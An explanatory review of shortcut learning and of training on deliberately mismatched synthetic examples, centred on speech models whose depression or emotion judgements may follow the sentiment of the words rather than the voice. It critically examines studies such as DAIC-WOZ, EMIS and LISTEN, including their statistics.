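# Training on deliberately mismatched synthetic examples to reduce reliance on spurious correlations: the case of voice and words

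## Spurious correlations and the idea of a deliberate mismatch

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the correct answer in the training data but doesn't make it correct. Classifiers readily learn such patterns, and a model that relies on one can do well on average but fail on cases where the pattern doesn't hold. One remedy is to add artificial training examples deliberately made so that the pattern points to the wrong answer. Researchers have tried this with photographs, with written text and, more recently, with synthetic speech.

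*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, a scoping review, covers 56 studies of depression. The signs a clinician could interpret were most often slower speech, longer or more frequent pauses, a quieter voice and lower or flatter pitch, though not every study found them. Suppose a developer trains a depression detector on recorded interviews in which the depressed people happen to say more sad things than the healthy ones. A depressed woman then tells the interviewer, slowly and in a flat voice, that work is going well and she had a lovely weekend. If the detector has learned to rely on sad words, it will class her as healthy.

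She is a realistic patient. In *On being and having*, a qualitative study of people with bipolar disorder, participants described "putting on a happy face" during depressive phases. *#MyDepressionLooksLike*, a study of Twitter posts, found 236 tweets about hiding depression behind a mask, often of smiles and jokes. These interviews and tweets show that people do this, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens in a clinic.

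The *target attribute* is what the model is meant to detect, here depression as expressed in the voice. The *correlated cue* is a property that tends to accompany the target attribute in the training data, here the sentiment of the words. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses the cue in place of the target attribute. In a *congruent example*, the cue and the target attribute agree in the usual way, as when a depressed voice speaks gloomy words or a healthy voice speaks cheerful ones. The woman with the lovely weekend is a *conflict example* because her words suggest the wrong label.

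*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) defines "spurious" causally. Roughly, a factor is spuriously correlated with a label if changing the factor would not affect whether the label applies, or vice versa. The background of a photograph is clearly spurious in this sense, since a gull in front of a forest is still a gull. Sad words are harder to classify, because depression can itself make people say sadder things, and then the words are a real symptom. Treating them as spurious means deciding that the detector should judge the voice. That decision seems reasonable wherever patients may choose their words to hide how they feel, but it does not follow from the data.

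### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers can easily adjust the strength of a correlation in a set of images, but not in a set of clinical interviews. A good deal of what they know about shortcuts comes from an artificial image collection called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The target attribute is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the background is the correlated cue. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The other 5% of each kind are the conflict examples. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds,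 so there are enough of the rare combinations to score.

Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model does worst on. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the usual way. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, where random guessing would get 50%. The average barely reflects this failure because the worst group is rare in the training set and so gets little weight.

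### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

Models are usually trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average loss over the training examples. In a training set of 100 examples, 95 congruent and 5 conflict, with the two labels equally common, a rule that uses only the cue gets 95 right. Suppose a second rule uses only the target attribute, but the attribute is hard to detect, so the rule is wrong 10% of the time regardless of the cue. Its average accuracy is 90%, lower than the cue rule's 95%, but its worst-group accuracy is also 90%, while the cue rule's is zero.

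In practice, classifiers minimise a smoother quantity than the number of errors, usually the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right label. With no information, the best a model can do is assign one half to each label, for a loss of 0.69 per example. With the cue alone, the best it can do is assign 95% to the label that the cue indicates. The loss is then about 0.05 on each congruent example and 3.00 on each conflict example, an average of 0.20. Using the cue therefore removes roughly seven tenths of the loss. The five conflict examples account for three quarters of what remains, so training still discourages relying on the cue alone. But a large network can reduce the loss on those five examples by memorising them, without learning anything general about the target attribute.

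There is decent evidence that networks do this. You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM and recorded its accuracy on each group, in training and in testing:

| Group | Type | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | congruent | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbird on water | congruent | 97.6% | 96.3% |
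| Landbird on water | conflict | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbird on land | conflict | 69.6% | 57.0% |

On the congruent groups, the network does about as well on new birds as on the birds it trained on, but on the conflict groups its accuracy drops by about 12 points. In their main tests, You et al. switched off the one, two or three channels with the largest gradients or weights. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points on the conflict groups and by at most about 2 on the congruent ones, while test accuracy on the conflict groups stayed fairly steady, as one would expect if those channels stored particular training images. Sagawa et al. provide clearer evidence of such memorization. Their network classified every training image correctly, including the conflict examples, but reached only 60% accuracy on the worst group in testing.

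The order in which a network learns features also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. The label depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit is useful alone. A third bit, the spurious cue, matches the label in all but a small share of examples. They proved that the network learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. Once it gets the congruent examples right by a wide margin, learning slows and the two-bit pattern stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on congruent examples and zero on conflict examples, even with enough data to learn the pattern if the cue were absent.

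The theorem assumes that the share of conflict examples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get larger. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, but it is more encouraging. It suggests that the network eventually learns the real pattern, though it doesn't forget the cue. A share of five in 100 looks more like the constant case, and developers can change the share.

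### Three remedies, and where the third came from

The remedies for shortcuts fall into three families. The first reweights the existing data so that each conflict example counts for more. The second changes the model or its loss, as Sagawa and colleagues did with a method called group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group in place of the average loss. The third generates the combinations that the training data lack. (Other divisions are possible. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), a benchmark study, puts reweighting and synthesis together as "data-centric" and opposes both to changes in the model.)

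Generating data can add new examples, whereas giving more weight to the 56 waterbirds only reuses the same images. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) warn in *SAGE* that this repetition encourages overfitting. Their method clusters each class's training images by appearance and uses an image generator to produce more images like those in the rare clusters. Yet group DRO with a strong penalty on large model weights raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% without any new images. Generated data should be judged against results like this as well as the 60% of plain ERM.

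The idea of making the missing examples is older than today's generators. Kaushik and colleagues trace one version of it to 2018, when Lu and colleagues swapped gendered words in text, so that a doctor who was "he" in one sentence became "she" in its copy. For images, the best-known early case is Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, suspected that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the usual image classifiers of the time, relied more on surface texture than on shape. They took ImageNet, a very large set of labelled photographs, and repainted every picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, keeping the original labels. After repainting, fur texture no longer helps identify a cat, but the cat's outline mostly survives.

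Geirhos and colleagues tested the effect of this training on stricter conflict examples, 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, the share that named the shape was 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, 81% for the same network trained on the repainted images, and 95.9% for human observers. They used a different style-transfer method for the test images than for the training images, so the result does not depend on the quirks of one method.

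Training the network only on repainted images lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training it on both sets and then fine-tuning it on the ordinary photographs brought accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the original figure.

Later work has disputed what those test images measure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "elephant skin" also carried colour and bits of local shape, and that it covered the background as well as the animal. When they removed one kind of information at a time from normal photographs, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and only 28% without local shape. The jump from 22% to 81% is still a large change in behaviour caused by the training data alone, but it is doubtful whether "texture" is the right name for the cue. Anyone who builds conflict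 examples risks misidentifying the cue in this way, since style transfer, or any other generator, may alter more than the intended property.

Whereas Geirhos and colleagues had changed the cue and kept the label, Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to change the label and keep nearly everything else. The workers rewrote negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive ones as negative, without making unnecessary edits. The film's genre stays the same in both versions. If horror reviews were mostly negative to begin with, each of those now has a positive version too, so the genre no longer predicts the verdict. Each revision took about five minutes and paid 65 cents, and the workers produced 1,707 revised reviews for the training set.

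### What is particular to speech

An editor can cut a bird out of a photograph, and a crowd worker can rewrite a sentence, but speech is harder to separate into parts. A recording carries the words, the voice and the speaker's identity in the same sound at the same moment. Pitch may be high because the sentence is a question, or because the speaker is excited or a child. Actors can say a cheerful line sadly, but it would be hard to get depressed patients to give cheerful interviews on request. A developer who wants many recordings of a depressed voice saying cheerful words more or less has to synthesise them.

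Text-to-speech (TTS) systems, which turn written text into audio, have recently become good enough to attempt this. In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a TTS system called IndexTTS2 to generate 77,559 clips that pair vocal emotion with word sentiment. The emotion came from recordings of 91 actors speaking neutral sentences, and the words came from Reddit comments that annotators had already labelled. In about 22,000 of the clips, the voice conflicts with the words, as when a sad voice says "I am fine".

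Three people then judged a sample of 150 clips, and their majority verdict matched the intended emotion 64.6% of the time, far above chance for five emotions. They mixed up emotions in much the same way as listeners had with the actors' original recordings, so part of the shortfall probably comes from acted emotion rather than the synthesis. Even so, if the sample is representative, listeners would dispute the label of about one clip in three.

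Other systems separate further factors. *FC-TTS* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes the speaking style from one recording and the speaker's timbre from another, and the text can be anything. *Causal Prosody Mediation for Text-to-Speech* (2026) treats prosody (here duration, pitch and energy) as the route by which emotion affects the sound, and trains a system to vary prosody independently of words and speaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *DepFlow* specifically for depression, to pair depressed voices with positive or neutral words.

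The separation is imperfect because the generator has also trained on correlated data. Lee and colleagues observe that most systems of this kind learn from recordings in which all the factors come from the same utterance, so they work best for combinations that occur naturally. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoEmo*, find that most expressive TTS systems impose a single emotion on the whole utterance and suppress mismatches between voice and text. *Cross-modal Consistency Guidance for Robust Emotion Control in Auto-Regressive TTS Models* (2025) addresses the loss of expressiveness and quality when the requested emotion conflicts with the words. Both papers offer ways to reduce the effect. Where it persists, a clip meant to combine a depressed voice with cheerful words may have a voice that sounds more cheerful than intended, making it a weaker conflict example than its label suggests.

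## Measuring the correlation and checking that models use it

Before generating any speech, a developer should count how often the cue accompanies the label in the training data. Even a strong association shows only that a model could use the cue as a shortcut, so the developer also has to test whether a trained model does. The count described below comes from depression interviews, while the model tests all concern emotion.

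### Sentiment and diagnosis in DAIC-WOZ

Li and colleagues measured the correlation in DAIC-WOZ, the corpus of 189 English-language interviews that they used to adapt DepFlow to depressed speech. Participants talked to "Ellie", an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) reports that this person had a fixed set of 191 prompts. Each participant has a score from 0 to 24 on the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire. Participants who score 10 or more are labelled as depressed, and individual utterances have no labels of their own.

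Li and colleagues took 9,234 utterances from the training set, leaving out any shorter than a second. They used the language model DeepSeek R1 to classify each one as positive, neutral or negative. The neutral shares below are what remains after subtracting the positive and negative shares from the total.

| Speaker | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 35.2% | 34.6% | 30.2% |
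| Depressed | 30.0% | 33.8% | 36.2% |

The difference goes in the expected direction. A chi-square test, which compares these counts with those expected if sentiment and diagnosis were unrelated, gives a statistic of 38.03 with two degrees of freedom. If the utterances were independent, chance alone would produce a value that large in fewer than one in 100 million samples. Li and colleagues conclude that sentiment in DAIC-WOZ is "strongly coupled" with the diagnosis.

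The word "strongly" is not justified by this test. Chi-square grows with the number of observations, so a small difference can give a tiny p-value if the table is big enough. Cramér's V corrects for this. It is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other:

V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1)))

N is the number of observations, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Here k is 2, so V = √(38.03 / 9,234), or about 0.064. By a common rule of thumb, 0.1 counts as a small association. In the earlier case of 95 congruent and 5 conflict examples, V would be 0.90 if both labels and both values of the cue were equally common.

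The same paper's table of participants shows that the p-value is a poor measure of a correlation's strength. In DAIC-WOZ, 31 of the 87 women and 26 of the 102 men count as depressed. This gives a V of 0.11, nearly twice the figure for sentiment, but the p-value is 0.13 because the table covers only 189 people.

The count also casts some doubt on Li and colleagues' reason for generating speech. They describe depressed speech with positive words as "severely underrepresented" in real data, yet 30% of the depressed participants' utterances are positive, or roughly 840 utterances, working back from the chi-square value. DAIC-WOZ may well lack depressed people who stay cheerful for a whole interview, like the woman with the lovely weekend, but a table of single utterances can't show how many there are.

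The figure of 0.064 may understate how much the words reveal about the diagnosis. If DeepSeek R1 misjudged some utterances at random, its mistakes would have pulled V towards zero. Sentiment is also a crude summary of what someone says. A flat remark about a change of medication is neutral in sentiment but might still reveal the diagnosis. A developer who cares about shortcuts through words in general should also train a classifier on the transcripts alone and see how well it does.

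### 107 people are not 9,234 observations

Another problem with the p-value is that the chi-square test treats every utterance as an independent observation. The utterances in the training set come from only 107 people, about 86 from each. All of a person's utterances carry the same diagnosis, and someone who makes one gloomy remark will probably make others.

A standard correction divides chi-square by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of utterances per person and ρ is the correlation between the sentiments of two utterances by the same person. Li and colleagues don't report ρ. If it were 0.06, the design effect would be about 6.1, the corrected chi-square about 6.2 and the p-value about 0.04. If it were 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.14. Both values are plausible, because some people talk more gloomily than others whether or not they are depressed. So it's unclear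 whether the association would hold in a new group of people.

A permutation test doesn't require a guess for ρ. The developer shuffles the diagnoses among the 107 people, keeping each person's utterances together, and recomputes chi-square. The developer repeats this several thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a chi-square of at least 38.03.

### How weak evidence adds up

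A weak association per utterance can still matter if a detector processes many utterances. The likelihood ratio of a negative utterance is 36.2 / 30.2, or about 1.2, meaning that an utterance from a depressed participant is about 1.2 times as likely to be negative as one from a healthy participant. The ratio for a positive utterance is about 0.85. If 30% of participants are depressed, one negative utterance raises the probability that its speaker is depressed from 30% to 34%.

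Suppose a detector scores each person by counting their negative utterances and subtracting the positive ones. Over 86 utterances, the average score is about +5.3 for depressed people and −4.3 for healthy ones. If the utterances are independent, the standard deviation is about 7.5 in both groups, so a cutoff halfway between the averages classifies about 74% of each group correctly. Li and colleagues test their detectors on each person's 20 longest utterances, and with 20 utterances the cutoff's accuracy drops to about 62%.

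These percentages are optimistic for the same reason that the p-value is. If ρ is 0.06, the standard deviation over 86 utterances is about two and a half times as large, and the 74% falls to about 60%.

Li and colleagues train their detector on ten-second pieces of single utterances, so the benefit of using sentiment depends on how well it predicts the label within one utterance. When the two labels are equally common, knowing the sentiment category reduces the best achievable log loss by about a third of one per cent, compared with roughly 70 per cent in the 95-to-5 example. Ordinary training therefore does very little to push the detector towards this shortcut, at least when sentiment is measured with DeepSeek R1's three categories.

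The detectors' scores also suggest that the correlation is weak. Without augmentation, the three detectors that Li and colleagues tested averaged between 51% and 53% across the depressed and healthy groups, where guessing gets 50%, so they can't have been getting much out of sentiment or the voice. "Weakly associated, and possibly exploitable over a long interview" would summarize the evidence more fairly than "strongly coupled".

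Burdisso and colleagues (2024), in a paper titled *DAIC-WOZ* after the corpus, found a strong bias in the interviewer's prompts and showed that models can use it as a shortcut. A detector given only the participant's audio doesn't receive those prompts, but the finding is a good reason to tabulate every cue the model could plausibly pick up, not only the one the developer had in mind.

### A neutral voice reading emotional words

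A simple way to test whether a model uses words is to remove the emotion from the voice and measure how well the model still performs. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, did this with versions of wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from large amounts of unlabelled speech. They had fine-tuned these models to rate recordings for valence (how positive the emotion is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). They used a text-to-speech system to read the transcripts in a neutral voice, then ran the models on the synthetic speech. The models kept much of their performance on valence but not on arousal or dominance.

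In a follow-up, Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, repeated the test with open-source tools on the whole test set of MSP-Podcast, a corpus of podcast speech. They measured agreement with human ratings by the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a model that has learned nothing:

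| Scale | Original recordings | Same words, neutral synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.634 | 0.386 |
| Arousal | 0.745 | 0.041 |
| Dominance | 0.635 | 0.048 |

The speech recogniser that produced the transcripts had a word error rate of about 35%, so the network reached 0.386 on badly garbled text. An earlier system had reached a similar score, 0.377, on the original recordings.

The result depended on how Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained the network. When they left the pre-trained layers unchanged and trained only a small output layer, valence agreement on the synthetic speech was 0.015. Fine-tuning the deeper layers on emotion labels brought out the network's ability to detect sentiment in words. Two models built on the same pre-trained network can therefore differ greatly in how much they rely on words, which is a reason to test each detector separately.

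They also synthesised short sentences from a template, such as "That was a dreadful flight", and swapped the adjective. On a scale from 0 to 1, average predicted valence was 0.395 with negative adjectives, 0.565 with neutral ones and 0.692 with positive ones, although only the step from negative to neutral was statistically significant.

Adding "not" to negative sentences should make them more positive, but their predicted valence fell slightly, from 0.395 to 0.372. This fall was not significant, but the one for neutral sentences was. In the training data, the number of negations had a correlation of −0.142 with valence, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that the network had learned from this to treat negation as bad. If they are right, even a weak correlation can affect a model's predictions, though this one was still more than twice as strong as the correlation between sentiment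 and diagnosis in DAIC-WOZ.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues present the use of words as part of the reason these networks predict valence so well, not as a fault. That is fair if the aim is to predict how a listener would rate the whole utterance. Using the words is a shortcut only if the target attribute is the emotion in the voice.

### Setting the voice against the words

Tests with a neutral voice show that a model can use words, but not whether it follows the voice or the words when they disagree. Researchers build conflict benchmarks to test this. Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025) made one called EMIS in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*. They had GPT-4.5 write 104 angry, happy, sad or neutral sentences. Some named the emotion, as in "I'm so happy we finally adopted a puppy!", and others only implied it. Three text-to-speech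 systems generated each sentence in an angry, a happy, a sad and a neutral voice, copying the emotion from recordings of human speakers. This produced 1,248 clips, 312 congruent and 936 in conflict.

The study tested four audio language models, which combine a speech encoder with a large language model and answer questions about a recording. The prompt told each model to judge by tone of voice alone and ignore the meaning of the words. When a sentence named an emotion, the models' answers matched the voice in only 25% to 29% of clips and the words in 80% to 100%.

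The second of those ranges shows that the models weren't guessing among the four emotions, although the first looks like guessing. A model that always follows the words will score exactly 25% on the voice, because it will be right in the quarter of the clips where the two match. On the clips from one of the synthesisers, Audio Flamingo 3 matched the words 100% of the time and the voice 25% of the time. Accuracy on the voice alone can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that follows the words, so a conflict test should always score the answers against both labels.

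Pooling all four models' answers, Corrêa and colleagues found a Cramér's V of 0.65 between the answer and the emotion of the words, and of 0.08 between the answer and the emotion of the voice. They call 0.08 a very small effect. (It is larger than the 0.064 for sentiment and diagnosis in DAIC-WOZ.)

The emotion in the voices was recognisable, so the models must have failed for another reason. Forty listeners identified the intended emotion in 39% to 62% of the synthetic clips they heard, depending on the synthesiser, and in 71% of human recordings. A conventional emotion recogniser, which works from the sound and has no language model, identified the voice's emotion in 46% to 53% of clips. It had an advantage because Corrêa and colleagues had fine-tuned it on part of the corpus whose recordings the synthesisers copied.

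The models also relied less on words when the sentences only implied an emotion. SALMONN's answers matched the words in 21% to 30% of these clips, while the other three models' answers still did in 66% to 92%.

*DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reused the EMIS clips to test seven models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered an open question about the speaker's tone, and another language model judged the answers. Only the 936 conflict clips were scored, where guessing would get 25% and following the words would get zero. Audio Flamingo 3 did best with 14.6%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.7% and GPT-4o-Audio 0.4%. Vague replies and refusals counted as wrong, so the words may not explain all of the shortfall. When the prompt also contained a false description of the voice that agreed with the words, no model scored above 3.4%.

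Yet some of the same models scored as high as 73% on clips where the words suggested the wrong age or gender for the speaker. So the voice does affect their answers, and the weakness is worse for emotion than for age or gender.

EMIS and DEAF consist of synthetic speech. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents LISTEN, a benchmark that uses human speech. It has 7,939 questions: 3,428 on emotional voices speaking neutral words, 3,155 on clips where voice and words agree, 381 on clips where they conflict, and 975 on sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs. The conflict clips are sarcastic lines from television.

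Given the audio alone, five models were right on 31% to 42% of the matched clips and 36% to 39% of the conflict clips. These ranges are similar, but the baselines differ: always choosing the most common emotion would score 26.5% on the matched clips and 39.0% on the conflict clips. All five models beat that baseline on the matched clips, but none did on the conflict clips. Their answers to the conflict clips were concentrated on "ridicule" and, to a lesser extent, "frustration". Chen, Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the models detected the sarcasm but couldn't identify the emotion behind it.

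The matched and conflict clips in LISTEN come from different corpora with different sets of emotions, so they can only be compared loosely. The neutral sentences allow a tighter comparison, because the researchers played the same clips with and without a written transcript. Adding the transcript cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, from 34.0% to 19.8%. The words contained no information about the emotion, but they still pulled the model's answers away from the voice. This isn't true of every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript.

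### A large drop that is mostly something else

The most striking figures come from a benchmark that has appeared under two names. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *When Tone and Words Disagree*, introduced it in January as CASE. In September Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, presented a benchmark of the same size and construction as TWIN-SER, with the same scores for the models they had in common. The two papers share several authors and should count as one piece of evidence. (Both also propose a new architecture as a remedy, first called FAS and then DAS.)

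To build it, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help write utterances whose words suggest one emotion while the situation calls for another. In one, an employee says "I love it. Another spreadsheet." in a gloomy voice. Each utterance was labeled with the emotion of the voice and the emotion of the words, then spoken by a commercial text-to-speech system in one of 21 voices. Twelve people checked the clips and removed those in which the intended emotion was weak or ambiguous, which left 378 clips, about 19 minutes of audio.

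For most of the baselines, Peng and colleagues froze an existing speech encoder and trained a small classifier on top of it, using 66 hours of speech from six corpora. One of these was ESD, in which actors speak English and Chinese. With HuBERT, an encoder that learns from unlabelled audio, the classifier scored 80.1% on held-out ESD recordings and 32.9% on the conflict clips. The researchers present such drops as clear evidence that existing models fail when tone and words conflict.

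The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because ESD consists of the same sentences spoken in each of five emotions, so the words can't be used to predict the label. Chen, Guo and colleagues use its English half in LISTEN as a source of neutral text for this reason. A classifier that gets 80% on ESD must be using the voice, so the drop to 32.9% can't be the loss of a word-based shortcut that had worked on ESD.

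The two tests differ in many other ways. The classifier was trained on other recordings from ESD, whereas the conflict clips are synthetic and come from a system that was not in its training data. Of the 378 clips, 230 are in Chinese, while four of the six training corpora are entirely English. The benchmark has seven emotions, ESD's five plus fear and disgust. The HuBERT classifier got none of the 61 fear and disgust clips right, and leaving them out would raise its score from 32.9% to about 39%.

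The researchers' own results on three other unfamiliar corpora, none of which contains deliberate conflicts, help to separate these effects:

| Model | ESD | Emo-Emilia | EmoDB (German) | EMOVO (Italian) | Conflict clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 80.1% | 34.4% | 53.0% | 29.1% | 32.9% |
| Whisper | 84.5% | 50.5% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 47.3% |
| Emotion2Vec | 51.4% | 52.8% | 71.2% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
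| Qwen2.5-Omni | 51.6% | 70.6% | 87.9% | 27.9% | 34.7% |

HuBERT does about as badly on Emo-Emilia and EMOVO as on the conflict clips, so most of its fall from 80.1% seems to be the usual drop when a model is tested on a new corpus. The evidence that conflict itself lowers scores is stronger for Qwen2.5-Omni, which scores 70.6% on Emo-Emilia and about half that on the conflict clips. But it does even worse on Italian speech without conflict, so the language or the recording style can lower its score just as much.

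Whisper scored highest of all the existing models on the conflict clips, at 47.3%. This is puzzling if encoders trained on text follow the words, because Whisper was trained to transcribe speech and Peng and colleagues describe it as biased towards meaning. Every clip in the benchmark is a conflict example, so a classifier that only followed the words would score zero. It would be more informative than the score alone to know how often each model's wrong answers match the emotion of the words, as Corrêa and colleagues reported for EMIS, and the benchmark has the labels to calculate this.

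### What a matched control would add

Isolating the effect of conflict would require congruent clips made in the same way. For example, the synthesiser that says "I love it. Another spreadsheet." in a gloomy voice would also say a sad sentence in the same speaker's gloomy voice. The label and the sound would stay much the same, but the words would no longer conflict with the voice. If HuBERT scored 40% on a set of such controls, conflict would account for about 7 points of its 47-point fall from ESD, and other differences would account for the remaining 40.

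A performance gap between congruent and conflict clips could arise because matching words help the model or because conflicting words mislead it. A second control, with neutral words in the gloomy voice, would separate these two effects.

EMIS comes close to this design because every sentence appears in every voice. The design also keeps the mix of emotions equal in the two conditions, which doesn't happen automatically. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, divided the test clips of an acted corpus into matched and mismatched ones. Sadness and anger made up more than half of the mismatched clips, while surprise and happiness were only about a tenth each. If a model recognizes sadness more accurately than surprise, comparing its overall accuracy on the two sets will be misleading.

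### Mismatch in ordinary recordings

Jing and Laban studied how much mismatch matters when nobody has engineered it. They used three existing corpora of human speech: scripted emotional sentences, dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and unscripted opinion videos. They estimated the valence, arousal and dominance of each utterance twice, once from the words, using a dictionary of rated words, and once from the sound, using a trained network. They converted the distance between the two estimates into a probability, which they used as the mismatch score. This score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human judgements of mismatch.

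They then checked whether the score predicted the errors of OpenAI's GPT-audio. Their main analysis controlled for emotion, prompt, clip length and how typical the clip was of its emotion. For two of the corpora, the analysis also accounted for repeated clips from the same speaker. When the model heard the audio, a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatch multiplied the odds of an error by 1.25 for the scripted sentences, 1.20 for the opinion videos and 1.15 for *Friends*. Without the controls, the odds ratio was about 1.8.

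These effects are modest. GPT-audio was wrong about 42% of the time on *Friends* with the simpler prompt, and an odds ratio of 1.15 would raise that to roughly 45%. Jing and Laban also tested two other model families on samples from *Friends* and the opinion videos and found no significant effect, but the samples were smaller and one of the models did poorly on the task overall.

The large contrast with EMIS has at least two likely reasons. First, natural mismatches are usually milder than a sentence about being happy to have a puppy spoken in a furious voice. Second, the correct answer in EMIS is by definition the emotion of the voice, whereas the people who labelled *Friends* could take the words into account, so a model that follows the words is often right by their standard. Conflict benchmarks measure what a model does when the cue fails completely, but not how often that happens in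 use.

All of these tests concern emotion, and most of the models in them contain a large language model or an encoder with extensive pre-training. One of Li and colleagues' depression detectors, a small network that takes a spectrogram as input, may be much less able to recognise words. Its developer could check this with little work before generating any conflict examples. One way is to have a neutral synthetic voice read the transcripts of held-out interviews and see whether the detector still separates depressed people from healthy ones. Another is to compare the detector's accuracy on positive and negative utterances from the same depressed people, using existing recordings.

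## Choosing which combinations to generate, and how many

The counts that reveal a correlation also show which examples are missing. The label y is depressed or healthy, and the cue c is negative or benign words, where "benign" covers both positive and neutral. P(y,c) is the share of training examples with each combination of label and cue. The aim is to move this distribution towards P(y)P(c), in which label and cue are independent. Negative words are then equally common among depressed and healthy speakers, so hearing them doesn't change the probability that the speaker is depressed.

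*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a jointly balanced distribution. It is obtained by multiplying the probability of each combination by P(y)P(c) / P(y,c), which leaves the mix of examples within each combination unchanged. Many developers balance only the classes, making each label equally common, but this doesn't make the label independent of the cue.

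One of their experiments shows the difference. A language model predicted from the text of Amazon reviews whether readers had found them helpful. The researchers had attached one of two meaningless endings to common words such as "the", and the ending was correlated with the label. On test reviews without this correlation, worst-group accuracy was 9% after class balancing and 40% after joint balancing. (Both figures are below chance. Helpfulness was hard to predict from the text, and overall accuracy was under 60% in both cases.)

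A conflict example takes its label from the target attribute, here the voice, because labelling it by its words would strengthen the shortcut. The developer also needs to know the cue's value for each example, although some methods, such as SAGE, are designed to find the rare combinations without cue labels.

### A worked example with four cells

Suppose a training set has 500 clips of depressed speakers, 400 of them with negative words, and 500 clips of healthy speakers, 100 of them with negative words. Depressed speakers outnumber healthy ones by four to one among the clips with negative words, and the ratio is reversed among the clips with benign words.

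The rare combinations are depressed-benign and healthy-negative, with 100 clips each. Generating 300 more of each brings all four combinations to 400 clips, so the words no longer carry any information about the label.

Suppose the developer generates only benign speech and adds n clips of it to each class. The depressed share of the benign clips becomes (100 + n) / (500 + 2n), which approaches one half as n grows. But none of the new clips has negative words, so the negative clips stay at 400 to 100 whatever n is.

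| | Original data (n = 0) | 600 benign clips added to each class (n = 600) | 300 added to each rare cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, negative words | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Depressed, benign words | 100 | 700 | 400 |
| Healthy, negative words | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Healthy, benign words | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Depressed share of negative clips | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Depressed share of benign clips | 20% | 41% | 50% |

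The benign-only plan uses twice as many synthetic clips as the other plan and removes only half of the shortcut. It helps the woman with the lovely weekend, because benign words are no longer good evidence of health, but it doesn't help a healthy man who had a terrible week and says so.

The plan also makes the shortcut less useful to learn. Knowing the words lowers the best achievable log loss by 28% at n = 0 but by only 8% at n = 600, mostly because negative clips have become rare. Still, the data contain no new evidence against the rule that negative words mean depression.

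*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this kind of evidence to screen text classifiers for shortcuts. Its "discriminative cell" is the group of examples in which a cue is present but suggests the wrong label. It checks whether the model predicts that wrong label more often in this cell than when the cue is absent. For the rule about negative words, the cell consists of healthy speakers with negative words, which benign-only generation leaves at 100.

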